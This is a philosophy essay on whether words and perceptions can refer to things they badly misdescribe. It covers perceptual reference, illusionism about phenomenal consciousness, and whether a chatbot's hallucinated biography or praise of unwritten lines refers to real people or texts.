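John Searle avoided this result by adding a causal condition to the description. On his view, Sally's experience presents a yellow cube *that is causing this experience*. The hidden cube no longer fits, because it isn't causing anything she sees. But Matthew Soteriou objects that we don't seem to be aware of things causing our experiences when we look at them. And the causal condition alone now picks out the white cube, with no contribution from the description of the cube.

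### Burge on picking out and attributing

Tyler Burge explains such errors by distinguishing two elements in perception. One picks out a particular thing, and the other attributes properties to it. *Origins of Objectivity*, a review of Burge's 2010 book of the same name, quotes him as saying that each element "functions fallibly". Perception picks out nothing in a hallucination, whereas in an illusion like Sally's it picks out a real thing but attributes the wrong properties to it.

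Burge compares the content of a perception to a phrase such as "that yellow cube" rather than to the sentence "that is a yellow cube". According to Quilty-Dunn and Green, in *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, he thinks that all the properties a perception attributes to an object help to guide reference. These attributions don't all have to be correct, because a visual system can use an object's apparent colour to pick it out from its surroundings even when that colour is wrong.

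However, Quilty-Dunn and Green report that Burge, in a 2009 paper, required some accuracy about *generic* shape for reference to bodies, which are roughly solid objects that hold together. The visual system can mistake a cube for a sphere, but it must be right that, for example, the thing has a boundary or that its parts cohere. In the 2010 book, Burge adds that infants and many animals can track a body through a change as great as one from a duck to a sphere, provided it stays bounded and cohesive.

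He also thinks accuracy matters to how perceptual states get their content. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that the colour we perceive something as having depends on patterns of causal interaction with the environment, including those in our ancestors' past. Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge*, reads him as requiring that a perceptual state be linked to some accurate ones. Sally can see a white cube as yellow because states of that type normally occur when people look at yellow things. Like Shea's requirement, this one applies to the type of state, so any particular perception of colour can be wrong.

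Burge's requirement about boundaries applies only to perceiving something as a body. Someone who mistakes a distant swarm of bees for a boulder is wrong that it is a solid, cohesive object, but can still point at it and ask, "What is that?" If their perception fails to refer to a *body*, it's because there isn't one, and they still see the swarm.

### Standing out from the surroundings

Causation alone doesn't determine what we see. The lamp that makes Sally's cube look yellow helps cause her experience, and dimming it would change that experience, but she doesn't see the lamp. Siegel (2006) argues in *How does visual phenomenology constrain object-seeing?* that what an experience is like also limits which objects someone can be seeing, and that some causal theories overlook this.

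One such limit may be that the object must look different from its surroundings. A diver who mistakes a camouflaged cuttlefish for a rock still sees it. The diver is badly wrong about what the animal is, but right that something is there, separate from the sand. A diver who can't tell the cuttlefish from the seabed arguably doesn't see it, even when looking straight at it.

This condition may be too strict. A person with their nose against a large white wall sees the wall, although it doesn't stand out from anything else in view. *Perceptual occlusion and the differentiation condition* proposes giving up the condition. French also doubts it in *Object Seeing and Spatial Perception*, but defends the weaker claim that anyone who sees an object sees some of its spatial properties. Sally meets this weaker requirement because she sees the white cube's shape.

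### Evans on knowing which thing it is

Gareth Evans set a stricter standard for thinking about a thing than for seeing it. As Textor explains in *The Semantic Challenge to Russell's Principle*, Bertrand Russell had held that we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with everything in it. Evans weakened this requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He held that to think about an object, a person must know *which* object it is, and so must be able to distinguish it from all others. A person can do this by perceiving the object, being able to recognise it, or knowing a fact that is true of it alone.

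Evans holds that to think of an object as "that", a perceiver must both receive information from it and be able to use that information to find it in the surrounding space. Sally would reach for the cube in the wrong direction, but if she walked around while watching it, she would soon discover the mirror and could then find the cube. Denying that she was thinking about the cube until then would be too strict. Evans's requirement is more plausible if it demands an ability to find the object than if it demands a true belief about where it is now.

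A case from Elizabeth Anscombe (1974) supports the idea that seeing something may not be enough for thinking about it. Sadie looks through a device that shows each eye a separate matchbox. The matchboxes are exactly alike, and it seems to her that she sees just one. Anscombe says that Sadie sees both. Openshaw and Weksler agree, pointing out that she would see one of them if she closed either eye. But if she thinks "that matchbox is yellow", there seems to be no reason to say her thought is about one rather than the other.

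Sadie may be right about the colour, shape and size of both matchboxes. Her one mistake is to take two things for one, and it seems to prevent her from thinking about either as "that". Sally makes two mistakes but can still think about the white cube. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to whether a thought refers. Sadie has no connection to either matchbox that she doesn't also have to the other.

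On both Evans's and Burge's views, Sally can think about a real cube and be wrong about its colour. Crawford (2018), in *Perceptual Demonstrative Thought*, contrasts Evans's view that a perceptual demonstrative thought depends on its object with Burge's view that it doesn't. If Sally were hallucinating, Evans would say that she had failed to have such a thought, and Burge would say that she had one without a referent.

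### Dickie on accuracy as a tendency

In *Fixing Reference* (2015), Imogen Dickie connects reference to accuracy without requiring any particular belief to be true. Dickie compares thinking about an object to having an instrument focused on it. In *1. The Theory of Reference is Retro-chic*, a blog post about the book, Dickie writes that information from a well-focused instrument will match the object unless an "unlucky spoiler" interferes, such as a dusty mirror or a cloud of cosmic dust.

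Heck, in *Cognitive Hunger*, discusses several versions of the principle. The simplest is roughly this:

A person's beliefs "*a* is F" are about an object *o* if and only if, given how the person justifies them, it would be bad luck if *o* were not F, and not just good luck if it were.

Dickie argues for one half of this from two premises. If a belief "*a* is F" is about *o*, then it is true exactly when *o* is F. And a justified belief is true unless the believer is unlucky. So justified beliefs about *o* will match *o* unless the believer is unlucky. *2. Reference and justification* (2017), another of Dickie's posts, notes that the other half, that this kind of focus is sufficient for reference, needs a longer argument.

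The principle gives the right result for Sally. She believes that the cube is yellow, is straight ahead and has six square sides. All three beliefs are true of the hidden cube and only the last is true of the white one, so the cluster theory would choose the hidden cube. But Sally is right about the hidden cube only by luck, because she would still believe the same things if someone painted it blue. Looking is normally a good way to find out about the white cube, and she is wrong about it only because of the unusual lighting and the disguised mirror.

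Dickie also uses the principle to argue that even a true core description may not determine a name's referent. Historians used the name "Geraint the Blue Bard" for whoever wrote a certain series of Welsh songs thought to be medieval, and spent years studying Geraint through the texts. The songs turned out to be forgeries by Edward Williams. Williams wrote the songs, so he fits the description that introduced the name, but the historians did not conclude that he was Geraint. Their methods would have got a medieval poet's life right, but would not have taught them about a later forger. Heck was at first astonished by Dickie's conclusion that "Geraint" did not refer to Williams, but now thinks it is probably right.

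The main objection is that the principle may be circular. It explains what a belief is about by how the person justifies it, but looking at the white cube seems to justify Sally's belief only if the belief is already about that cube. Dickie, in *5. A virtuous circle*, answers that forming beliefs from perception is so basic that we shouldn't expect its justification to work like that of a scientific theory. Dickie's positive account starts from what motivates the perceiver. In *3. The mind needs to think about things outside itself*, Dickie (2017) describes how Robin Hood's intention to hit a target guides how he draws and aims. Similarly, Dickie thinks, a need to represent things outside the mind guides how we collect information about an object. Doing so is justified because it serves that need and reliably satisfies it.

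Heck doubts that people have the need Dickie describes, a felt hunger for something to think about. Heck suspects that most people who have ever lived had too little leisure to feel it, and it seems an odd explanation of what apes think about. Heck suggests that the need to represent comes from more ordinary needs. An animal that leaves its shelter to find food has to find its way back, so it needs a reasonably accurate map. This would change Dickie's account of justification but not the principle, much of which Heck suggests could be stated in terms of how people form and maintain beliefs.

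Another problem is that Dickie's final version seems to require the method to get *every* property right unless the perceiver is unlucky. The moon looks larger near the horizon to almost everyone, so a child who believes it really is larger there is wrong without being unusually unlucky. Dickie could call this a circumstance that the child need not guard against. It seems simpler to require only that the method tend to get enough of the object's properties right, although we would again have to say how many are enough.

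### Tracking identical objects

In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) studied how people keep track of objects they can't tell apart by appearance. In the first of two experiments, seven students watched ten identical white crosses on a screen. One to five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All ten then moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a square in the centre. When a small white square briefly replaced one of the crosses, the students had to press a key if that cross was a target.

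The students missed only 9.3 per cent of the flashes on targets, and wrongly responded to a flash on another cross in 4.9 per cent of trials. With five targets, they still caught 85.6 per cent of the target flashes. Once the crosses were moving, the targets looked the same as the others, so the students must have kept track of them from the start.

They might have done this by attending to one target at a time, remembering its position and looking for the cross nearest that position on the next round. Pylyshyn and Storm designed their second experiment to make this strategy fail. Eleven graduate students tracked four targets among eight crosses. The shortest path linking the targets averaged 34 degrees of visual angle (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length). By the fastest published estimate, attention took 4 milliseconds to cross a degree, so each round would take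 34 × 4 = 136 milliseconds. In that time, a cross moving at the average speed of 7.6 degrees per second would travel about one degree. Since there was always another cross within 1.5 degrees, the cross nearest a target's remembered position would often be the wrong one.

Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that, at that speed of attention, the strategy would succeed less than 8 per cent of the time, or less than 20 per cent if the students also predicted where each target was going. Even on generous assumptions, it should have succeeded no more than about 40 per cent of the time. The students correctly identified 87 per cent of the flashes on targets.

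Pylyshyn and Storm concluded that the visual system has a small number of pointers that stay attached to objects as they move. Pylyshyn later argued that a pointer attaches to an object through a "brute causal mechanism", without requiring the visual system to record any of the object's properties. This account is a perceptual counterpart of the causal view of names.

Later work raised doubts about the mechanism. People can track considerably more than four objects if the objects move slowly, which is hard to explain if the number of pointers is fixed. Other researchers argued that attention might jump quickly from target to target instead of sweeping across the space between them, in which case tracking the targets one at a time could explain the results. Neither point undermines the observation that people can keep track of things that look exactly alike. But because the crosses never changed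 colour or shape, the experiments couldn't show whether observers record those properties, or use them when they can.

### Colour and shape during tracking

Quilty-Dunn and Green describe an unpublished study by Brian Scholl and colleagues in which objects often changed colour or shape while hidden behind a barrier. Observers had to say whether a particular object had changed, and they did no better for the objects they were tracking than for the others. Bahrami (2003) instead hid the changes behind brief splashes on the screen, and found that observers noticed more changes in tracked objects than in the others. But they still missed many changes in objects they tracked successfully.

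These results show that people can track an object without being able to report a change in its colour or shape. They don't show that observers failed to experience the object's colour or perceived the wrong one. An observer might see the new colour correctly but have forgotten the old one.

Zhou and colleagues (2010) changed the objects' colour, brightness and shape unpredictably during tracking. Turning a circle into a square made no difference, but punching a hole in a circle disrupted tracking. This fits Burge's idea that only very general features of shape matter, though the experiment tested what happens when a feature changes, not when it is misperceived.

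Other experiments show that colour sometimes matters too. In one kind of test, a letter appears inside an object and disappears, the object moves, and a letter appears again. People usually respond faster if the same letter returns in the same object, which suggests that the visual system keeps a record for each object. Moore and colleagues (2010) found that this advantage disappeared when the objects abruptly changed colour, even though they moved along a continuous, visible path. Hollingworth and colleagues (2008) asked people to look at one of several coloured disks arranged in a circle. They sometimes rotated the circle during the eye movement, so that the eyes landed halfway between two disks. The next eye movement went to the correct disk in 98 per cent of trials, evidently because people used its colour.

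Hein and Moore showed people three objects in a row and then, after a brief gap, the same row shifted to the right. People see either the whole row moving or one object jumping over the other two. They saw the whole row move only 22 per cent of the time when differences in brightness favoured the jump, but 85 per cent of the time when the differences favoured movement of the whole row.

Quilty-Dunn and Green conclude that the visual system uses different properties to follow objects in different situations, depending partly on which are reliable. This counts against Pylyshyn's claim that it uses none and the view that it uses only location and movement. But a property can help without being perceived accurately. If a white disk among blue ones looks yellow because of the lighting, its apparent colour still helps us follow it, as long as it keeps looking yellow.

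### Location and continuity

Perceiving an object doesn't require perceiving its true location, as Sally's case and an ordinary sunset both show. Because the atmosphere bends light, we can still see the sun for a couple of minutes after it drops below the geometrical horizon. We are right about which thing we are looking at even though we are wrong about its direction.

Apparent location does help us keep track of an object over time. Keane and Pylyshyn (2006) made tracked objects vanish briefly, and found that people tracked them better when the objects reappeared where they had vanished than when they reappeared further along their path. The visual system had apparently recorded where each object was last seen. Raftopoulos and Müller (2006), in *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference*, treat such information as central to fixing what a perceptual "that" refers to, because it establishes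 that there is a separate, persisting object. But a record of apparent positions can establish this even if all the positions are wrong by the same amount, as they would be if Sally watched the white cube move in the mirror.

Continuity over time is more plausibly necessary, but only for continuing to refer to the same thing. We can see a firefly that flashes once, even if we never find it again. If a conjuror secretly swaps one coin for another, someone who thinks "that coin is still there" is wrong about continuity but can still see the second coin. To go on thinking about the *first* coin as "that", the person would need a connection to it that survived the swap, such as memory, but their beliefs about continuity could still be false.

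So seeing a thing at a given moment requires neither true location nor continuity. The most plausible remaining accuracy requirement is that the perceiver gets something right about the thing's spatial properties, perhaps only that it extends across part of the scene. Even the person with their nose against the wall meets this requirement, which is far weaker than requiring the structure of the experience to match the structure of the wall.

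## Whether "consciousness" refers if we misdescribe it

People can think about their own experiences. Someone with a headache, for example, can attend to it and think "this feeling is getting worse". Philosophers use the term "phenomenal consciousness" for what it is like to have a headache, see red or smell coffee.

Physicalists hold that nothing exists except physical things and whatever depends on them. Some, called illusionists, conclude that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Others, called a posteriori physicalists, say that it exists and is a state of the brain, but that nobody could have discovered this just by thinking about experience, any more than people could have discovered that water is H₂O just by thinking about water.

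The two groups seem to agree about what the world contains. They also agree that people are badly wrong about their experiences, for example in thinking they are something beyond the brain. They disagree about whether "phenomenal consciousness" refers to anything despite that mistake.

### Frankish on quasi-phenomenal properties

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) asks what we should do if someone seemed to move objects by thought alone. We could accept a new psychic force, try to explain the feat by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. He thinks we should take the third approach with consciousness.

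Experiences seem to have phenomenal properties, such as the painful feel of a pain. These properties seem simple, private and indescribable, and we seem to know them directly. Frankish thinks that no experience has these properties, and that experiences instead have *quasi-phenomenal* properties, which are physical properties that we typically misrepresent as phenomenal when we introspect. For example, when you look at a tomato, some physical property of your brain state leads you to judge that your experience has a reddish feel. That property, which may be very complicated, is quasi-phenomenal redness.

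In *The illusion of conscious experience*, François Kammerer points out that illusionists can accept that the judgement "I am in pain" reliably tracks an important psychological property. They deny only that the property is phenomenal, so they don't have to say that introspection is useless.

In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) illustrates this with the Penrose triangle, a shape that no solid object could have. Richard Gregory made an ungainly object that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from exactly the right angle. Nicholas Humphrey calls it the Gregundrum. Someone who picked out objects because they looked like Penrose triangles would be good at finding Gregundrums, but would believe that each one was a solid Penrose triangle, which is impossible.

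Frankish suggests one way in which phenomenal concepts could track something without referring to it. Such a concept might combine an ability to recognise a certain state with a theory about it, so that it means "phenomenal property of *this* kind". The ability picks out a real physical property, but that property isn't phenomenal, so the whole concept refers to nothing. Frankish compares this to a credulous spectator at a séance saying "that kind of ectoplasm" (the ghostly substance that mediums supposedly gave off). The spectator may be looking at a strip of cloth, and may in one sense be talking about it, as Donnellan's partygoer was talking about the man with the water, but the word "ectoplasm" doesn't refer to cloth.

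However, Frankish doesn't think we have to talk this way. When scientists learned that colours depend on perceivers, they came to think of colours as the properties that cause our colour sensations, rather than concluding that tomatoes have no colour. We could similarly start using "phenomenal properties" for quasi-phenomenal ones. Frankish advises scientists against this because people associate the phrase so closely with dualism, the view that the mind is not physical.

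Frankish also says that consciousness exists in a broad sense. Eric Schwitzgebel defined consciousness as the most obvious feature that examples such as sensations and vivid emotions share, and that things like the release of growth hormone lack. Frankish accepts that this definition picks out something real. Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary that Frankish checked in 2025, describes consciousness as real but not what it seems. The dispute is therefore about "phenomenal consciousness", or "consciousness" used in that narrower sense.

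### Phenomenal concepts and direct reference

Most physicalists would also rather use "illusionist" in the narrower sense. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, Papineau (2019) says the standard view is that consciousness exists and people have many false ideas about it. He objects to David Chalmers calling everyone who rejects those ideas an illusionist, because that leaves no room for the standard view.

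These physicalists appeal to phenomenal concepts to explain how people could have been referring to brain states while believing they weren't. Phenomenal concepts are the ones we use when we attend to an experience and think of it as "this feeling". Following Brian Loar, many physicalists hold that these concepts refer directly, so no description has to be true of the experience. Phenomenal concepts are like names on the causal view in this respect, but they need no chain of speakers because the thinker is having the experience.

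In *Illusionism's discontent*, Balog proposes that an experience is literally part of the concept we use to think about it. When someone attends to their excitement and thinks "this feeling", the excitement is part of the thought and helps to determine what the thought is about. Concepts don't usually work this way. The brain state behind someone's concept of an atom is made of atoms, but that has nothing to do with why the concept refers to atoms.

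On this account, the thought "this feeling" contains no information about what the feeling does or what it consists of. So people won't be able to deduce what excitement feels like from neuroscience, however much of it they learn. Balog concludes that physicalism would seem puzzling even if it were true.

In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) argues that we can reject illusionism without further evidence. An illusionist has to say something like "I am aware of what appears to be a pain, but there is no pain." Balog answers that to think "what appears to be a pain", a person must attend to an experience, and an experience that appears to be a pain is a pain. We can explain belief in ghosts by saying that something else looked like a ghost, but Balog thinks no such explanation could work for a concept of the appearance itself.

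Balog also presents illusionists with a dilemma. If phenomenal concepts refer to properties that nothing has, it seems miraculous that we can think about so many of them so directly. We can build the concept of a unicorn out of other concepts, but the concept "this feeling" doesn't seem to have parts. If phenomenal concepts refer to no properties at all, they are "mental junk", and it's hard to see how we could understand what illusionists are denying.

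Frankish answers that a pain can seem to be present because the brain represents one as present, and that this representation need not have a painful feel. Many people find this almost impossible to imagine, and Kammerer agrees that it is much harder than imagining that we are hallucinating our own hands. On Kammerer's proposal, as Frankish explains it, we ordinarily think of an illusory experience as one that affects us just as an accurate experience would, although its object is absent. But anyone affected just as they would be by an accurate experience of their own pain must be in pain, so an illusory pain is a contradiction under our ordinary idea of an illusion. If Kammerer is right, illusionists need a different idea of an illusion, and our difficulty in imagining their view is not good evidence against it.

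Frankish answers the dilemma by suggesting that phenomenal concepts have more parts than they seem to. People with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but don't find them unpleasant, so perhaps the ordinary concept of pain has a separate emotional component. He admits that explaining what phenomenal concepts mean will be a major challenge for illusionists. But Balog has something to explain as well, since, as Frankish points out, putting iron filings into a representation wouldn't make it represent iron, and Balog says only that containing an experience *partly* determines what a concept refers to.

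If Balog is right, reference to experiences can survive almost any error about their nature. People could be wrong that their pains are private, indescribable and non-physical and still be thinking about those pains, though they couldn't be wrong that they were in pain.

### Tartaglia and Byrne on misrepresentation

Tartaglia argues in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that physicalists can't keep our ordinary concept of consciousness if it misdescribes brain states as badly as their view implies. We learn what phenomenal red is by contrasting it with the red of a flower. Everyone can see the flower's colour, but phenomenal red exists only for the person having the experience. We think of it as unlike anything on the petals or in the brain. If it is a brain state, Tartaglia says, we are misconceiving that state "beyond all recognition". He allows that we might still somehow be thinking about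 the brain state, but says the thing we take ourselves to be aware of would be an illusion.

Tartaglia also denies that phenomenal concepts are neutral about the nature of experiences. If they were, he argues, the problem of consciousness would never have arisen. (He agrees with Frankish that physicalists should be illusionists, but he has since given up physicalism and remained an illusionist.)

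Byrne (2016), in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent?*, answers an earlier version of Tartaglia's argument. Byrne imagines that Alice has a phenomenal concept of what pain is like and a scientific concept of a property of the nervous system, and does not know that they are concepts of the same thing. Neither concept misrepresents anything. If she concludes that what pain is like and the property are different, her belief is false, though it may be reasonable given her evidence. The mistake may lie in her knowledge of neuroscience or her judgement of the philosophical arguments, rather than in either concept.

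Byrne draws a comparison with Kripke's example of someone who hears about Paderewski in two different settings. This person has two concepts of one man but falsely believes that they are of two men with the same name. It would be odd to say that one of the concepts misrepresents Paderewski, since there would be no reason to choose that one over the other.

Tartaglia had also argued that physicalists make the appearance of pain essential to a certain brain state, even though scientists could explain what that state is without mentioning how anything appears. Byrne answers that a scientific explanation need not mention everything essential to a thing. For example, some philosophers think no animal could have had different parents, but a zoologist can explain what an animal is without identifying its parents.

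Byrne is right that we can have a false belief about something without having a faulty concept of it. But he and Tartaglia disagree about which of our ideas belong to the concept. Tartaglia includes the idea that experiences are private and unlike anything physical, while Byrne counts the idea that they are non-physical as a further belief. Psillos faced the same difficulty in deciding how much to include in the core description of a scientific term.

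Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, argues that if phenomenal consciousness is non-physical by definition and nothing is non-physical, then phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist. But if we have already identified it in some other way, we were only wrong to think it is non-physical. Niikawa concludes that illusionists and their opponents mean different things by "phenomenal consciousness".

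### Caloric, stars and consciousness

In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau (2024) try to explain how a single word could support both positions. Like Psillos, they think a word needs enough description to solve the qua problem by picking out one thing, but not so much that nothing fits the description.

Between these extremes, people who use the word have no reason to decide exactly what something must be like for the word to apply to it. For example, scientists need to think of atoms as small particles that combine chemically, with one kind for each element. It makes no difference whether the concept of an atom also includes having a nucleus, because all the particles that meet the other requirements have one.

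We can state this more generally. Let C be the requirements that are definitely part of a term *t*, and let B be a further belief that everyone holds about its referent. There are two ways to make the term precise:

- lenient: *t* refers to *x* if and only if C(*x*)
- strict: *t* refers to *x* if and only if C(*x*) and B(*x*)

If the thing that satisfies C also satisfies B, both versions give the term the same referent. Speakers who are confident that it satisfies B therefore have no reason to choose between the versions. But if they discover that it doesn't, the term has a referent on the lenient version and none on the strict one. Brown and Papineau argue that speakers then have to choose, and that nothing in their earlier use of the term makes either choice correct.

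| Term | What it was for | What people believed | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" | Bright points in the night sky | Spheres carry them around the earth | Stars are distant sources of light | There are no stars |
| "Caloric" | What passes from hot things to cold ones | It is a fluid | Caloric is kinetic energy | There is no caloric |
| "Free will" | Uncoerced decisions | They are exempt from physical law | Free decisions obey physical law | There is no free will |
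| "Consciousness" | Inner states, such as pains, that we can introspect | They are not physical | Conscious states are brain states | There is no consciousness |

When astronomers discovered that they had been wrong about what stars were, they still took "star" to refer, whereas nineteenth-century physicists concluded that "caloric" referred to nothing. Brown and Papineau think that each group could have chosen differently without making a mistake, and that the same is true of "consciousness". Until recently, nearly everyone was confident that conscious states were non-physical, so nobody needed to decide whether this was part of what the word meant. Physicalists now have to decide. Illusionists treat it as part of the meaning and conclude that the word doesn't refer, while a posteriori physicalists think the word refers to physical states.

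This doesn't make every question about consciousness a question about words. Without using the word "conscious", we can still ask whether someone who has only ever seen black and white would learn a new fact about the world on first seeing red, or whether an exact physical copy of a person would have to be like that person in every way.

Brown and Papineau also deny that their view makes it indeterminate whether cats are conscious, because cats could count as conscious on either version. That seems wrong if physicalism is true, because then nothing is conscious on the strict version. But they can say that this particular indeterminacy gives us no reason to treat cats differently from people.

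### Whether earlier usage always leaves a choice

Brown and Papineau make their claim about many theoretical terms, but it probably doesn't extend to names. People who learn that Peano didn't originate the axioms named after him don't have to decide whether he existed.

"Witch" is a harder case, because if the people who persecuted women at Salem had become convinced that the women had no supernatural powers, they would surely have stopped calling them witches. Brown and Papineau answer that practical pressure to stop would have been strong even if the word's meaning left both options open. But if everyone who understood the word would have reacted the same way, that seems good evidence about what it meant. We could say the same about "star", since Brown and Papineau don't name any astronomer who concluded that there were no stars. "Consciousness" is a better example of indeterminacy than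 "star", because philosophers who understand the word and agree about physicalism do react differently.

Jesse Prinz argues that we learn words for experiences from examples, so the words refer to whatever physical states those examples are. Frankish replies that a word we learn by pointing can also have a descriptive part. The word "witch" supports his reply, since people at Salem could point to the women they called witches, even though none of them were witches.

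Brown and Papineau's view also has an odd consequence for past remarks. Suppose a medieval sailor said, "That star is low tonight." If it was indeterminate whether "star" referred to anything, his remark seems to have been neither definitely true nor definitely false. It is more natural to say he was referring to a particular light in the sky, just as Priestley referred to the gas in his jar. Brown and Papineau could accept this and say that only general claims, such as "there are stars", lacked a definite truth value.

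A more serious question is whether illusionists and a posteriori physicalists agree about the world. Balog describes the phenomenal character of experience as "something very substantial, very spectacular". Illusionists will ask whether this is more than a physical property that makes us judge that our experiences have a special feel. If it is, the two sides disagree about what experiences are like, and not just about a word. If it isn't, Frankish thinks Balog's sort of physicalism amounts to illusionism. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, says the difference is merely verbal on *some* physicalist views, which seems the safer conclusion.

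Dualists have less reason to accept the diagnosis. Brown and Papineau say that "conscious" is indeterminate even if dualism is true, although we would then never need to choose between the two versions, because conscious states would satisfy both. But many dualists think that we are directly aware of what experiences are and that this awareness shows that experiences are not physical, which would exclude the lenient version from the start.

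Brown and Papineau consider a world in which some people have non-physical souls that give them minds, while others are purely physical. If only the people with souls would be conscious, that suggests the strict version is correct. Brown and Papineau reply that the purely physical people would show the same signs of itches and pains, so we would have no reason to deny that they are conscious unless we already accepted the strict version. A dualist will answer that showing signs of pain is not the same as feeling it, and that whether the purely physical people feel anything is a question of fact. So the diagnosis applies at most to the dispute among physicalists.

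Within those limits, I think Brown and Papineau are probably right, partly because Frankish himself treats the question as a practical one. He thinks that calling brain states "phenomenal" would mislead people, whereas Brown and Papineau think it more sensible to accept that conscious states are physical than to deny that consciousness exists. They can all agree about how wrong our conception of experience is and still make different choices about the word. How wrong we can be and still refer with a term like this depends partly on how we decide to go on using it, so we can't find the answer by studying the error more closely.

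## Whether a language model's words refer to what they misdescribe

Suppose Joan Hebden is a retired botanist who published a few papers on mosses. Someone asks a chatbot for her biography, and it produces four paragraphs describing a lawyer who wrote prize-winning novels and died in 1998. Almost none of this is true of the botanist. Is the text a false account of her, or is it about no one?

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026), it praised lines she had never written, including a remark about Instagram, and she answered that the lines weren't in the piece. Her answer makes sense only if the chatbot's sentences were about her essay. Stone and Stojnić argue that whenever we call an output a hallucination, we assume its words could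 have referred to real things.

Most philosophers who discuss such cases ask what the output's words semantically refer to, not whether the chatbot means to talk about anyone. A name on a screen might refer to Hebden even if the chatbot means nothing at all.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for doubting that a language model's words are connected to the world. In 2020 they imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by listening in on people on land. In Koch's retelling in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the octopus might learn to use the word "coconut" exactly as people do. But it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what "coconut" means. They think the same is true of a language model trained only on text, because text provides evidence about how words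 go together but not about what they stand for.

Many current chatbots also process images, which weakens the comparison with the octopus. But Hebden may never have appeared in a picture, in which case the chatbot, like the octopus, has only text from which to learn her name.

Bender and Koller's octopus argument concerns what a system could *learn*. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that a word might refer to something even if its user hasn't learned what that thing is. Kripke's man in the street can't tell Feynman from any other physicist, but he still refers to Feynman. So we could accept everything Bender and Koller say about the octopus's ignorance and still think that its word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

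### Inheriting reference from human writers

Mandelkern and Linzen compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace those words. In the other, a student called Luke texts the sentence. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false, since Gödel proved the theorem. Yet Luke's message is a false claim about Peano, while the ants' trail isn't a claim about anyone.

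Mandelkern and Linzen explain this difference by Luke's membership of a speech community whose use of the name leads back to Peano, not by his knowledge of Peano, since he has hardly any. If a language model belongs to such a community, the names it uses refer too, however wrong its sentences are. Mandelkern and Linzen think chatbots look more like Luke than like the ants, because chatbots take part in fairly ordinary conversations, but they don't claim to have settled whether this is enough for membership.

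They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes "Peano". This is good evidence that a language user can refer to things while cut off from them. But Izzy presumably has thoughts and intentions, so his case doesn't show that a system without a mind could do the same.

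Koch addresses that harder case by assuming that language models have no mental states. He proposes two conditions for joining a chain of uses. First, when a speaker picks up a name, something must ensure that the speaker will keep using it as others do. Second, the speaker must not later form an intention to use it differently. People usually meet the first condition by intending to follow other speakers. Koch thinks a model meets it through training, because developers build models to keep using words as they are used in the training text. A model without intentions also meets the second condition, because it can't form a conflicting one.

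Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from Evans's version of the causal view instead. They want to remove from theories of reference whatever applies only to human beings. Their main example in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) is an imaginary neural network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550, and they ask what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Under their condition for names, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. The condition requires neither a speech community nor any intention.

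All three accounts allow the biography to be about Hebden even if it is almost entirely false, but they can disagree about whom a name refers to. Suppose that a famous novelist was also called Joan Hebden, and that nearly every use of the name in the training text was about the novelist. She is then the dominant source of the chatbot's information, so Cappelen and Dever's condition seems to imply that the biography is about her and may be largely true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the same problem with the name "Muhammad". If a famous boxer were the dominant source for that name, a chatbot that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

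We can avoid this result by considering the conversation. Koch allows that a chatbot could inherit a name's reference from a user's message, though only within that chat. If the user asked about "Joan Hebden, who worked on mosses", the user's name refers to the botanist, and the answer inherits that reference. The biography is then about the botanist, but it describes her with facts about the novelist. It is natural to say the same of the student who muddled her notes on Feynman.

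### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the biography isn't about anyone. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if someone uses them with certain intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat, as everyone else can see. They expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. But her sentence would be true if "bat" referred to sports equipment, so her intention must determine which sort of bat she is talking about.

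They extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous within a language. The same string of letters could belong to many possible languages. "Boot" can refer to part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English. So a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another, even if the speaker couldn't put this into words. They also appeal to Kripke's requirement that people who borrow a name intend to keep its reference, and to his example of someone who doesn't meet it because he uses "Napoleon" to name his aardvark.

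Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require a minimal, unspoken intention of this kind, and leave open whether models can have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking they can't:

- Before a model processes any text, software cuts the text into pieces that often aren't words and gives each piece a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment.
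- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its design indicates that its numbers stand for words.
- Training teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, not to communicate.

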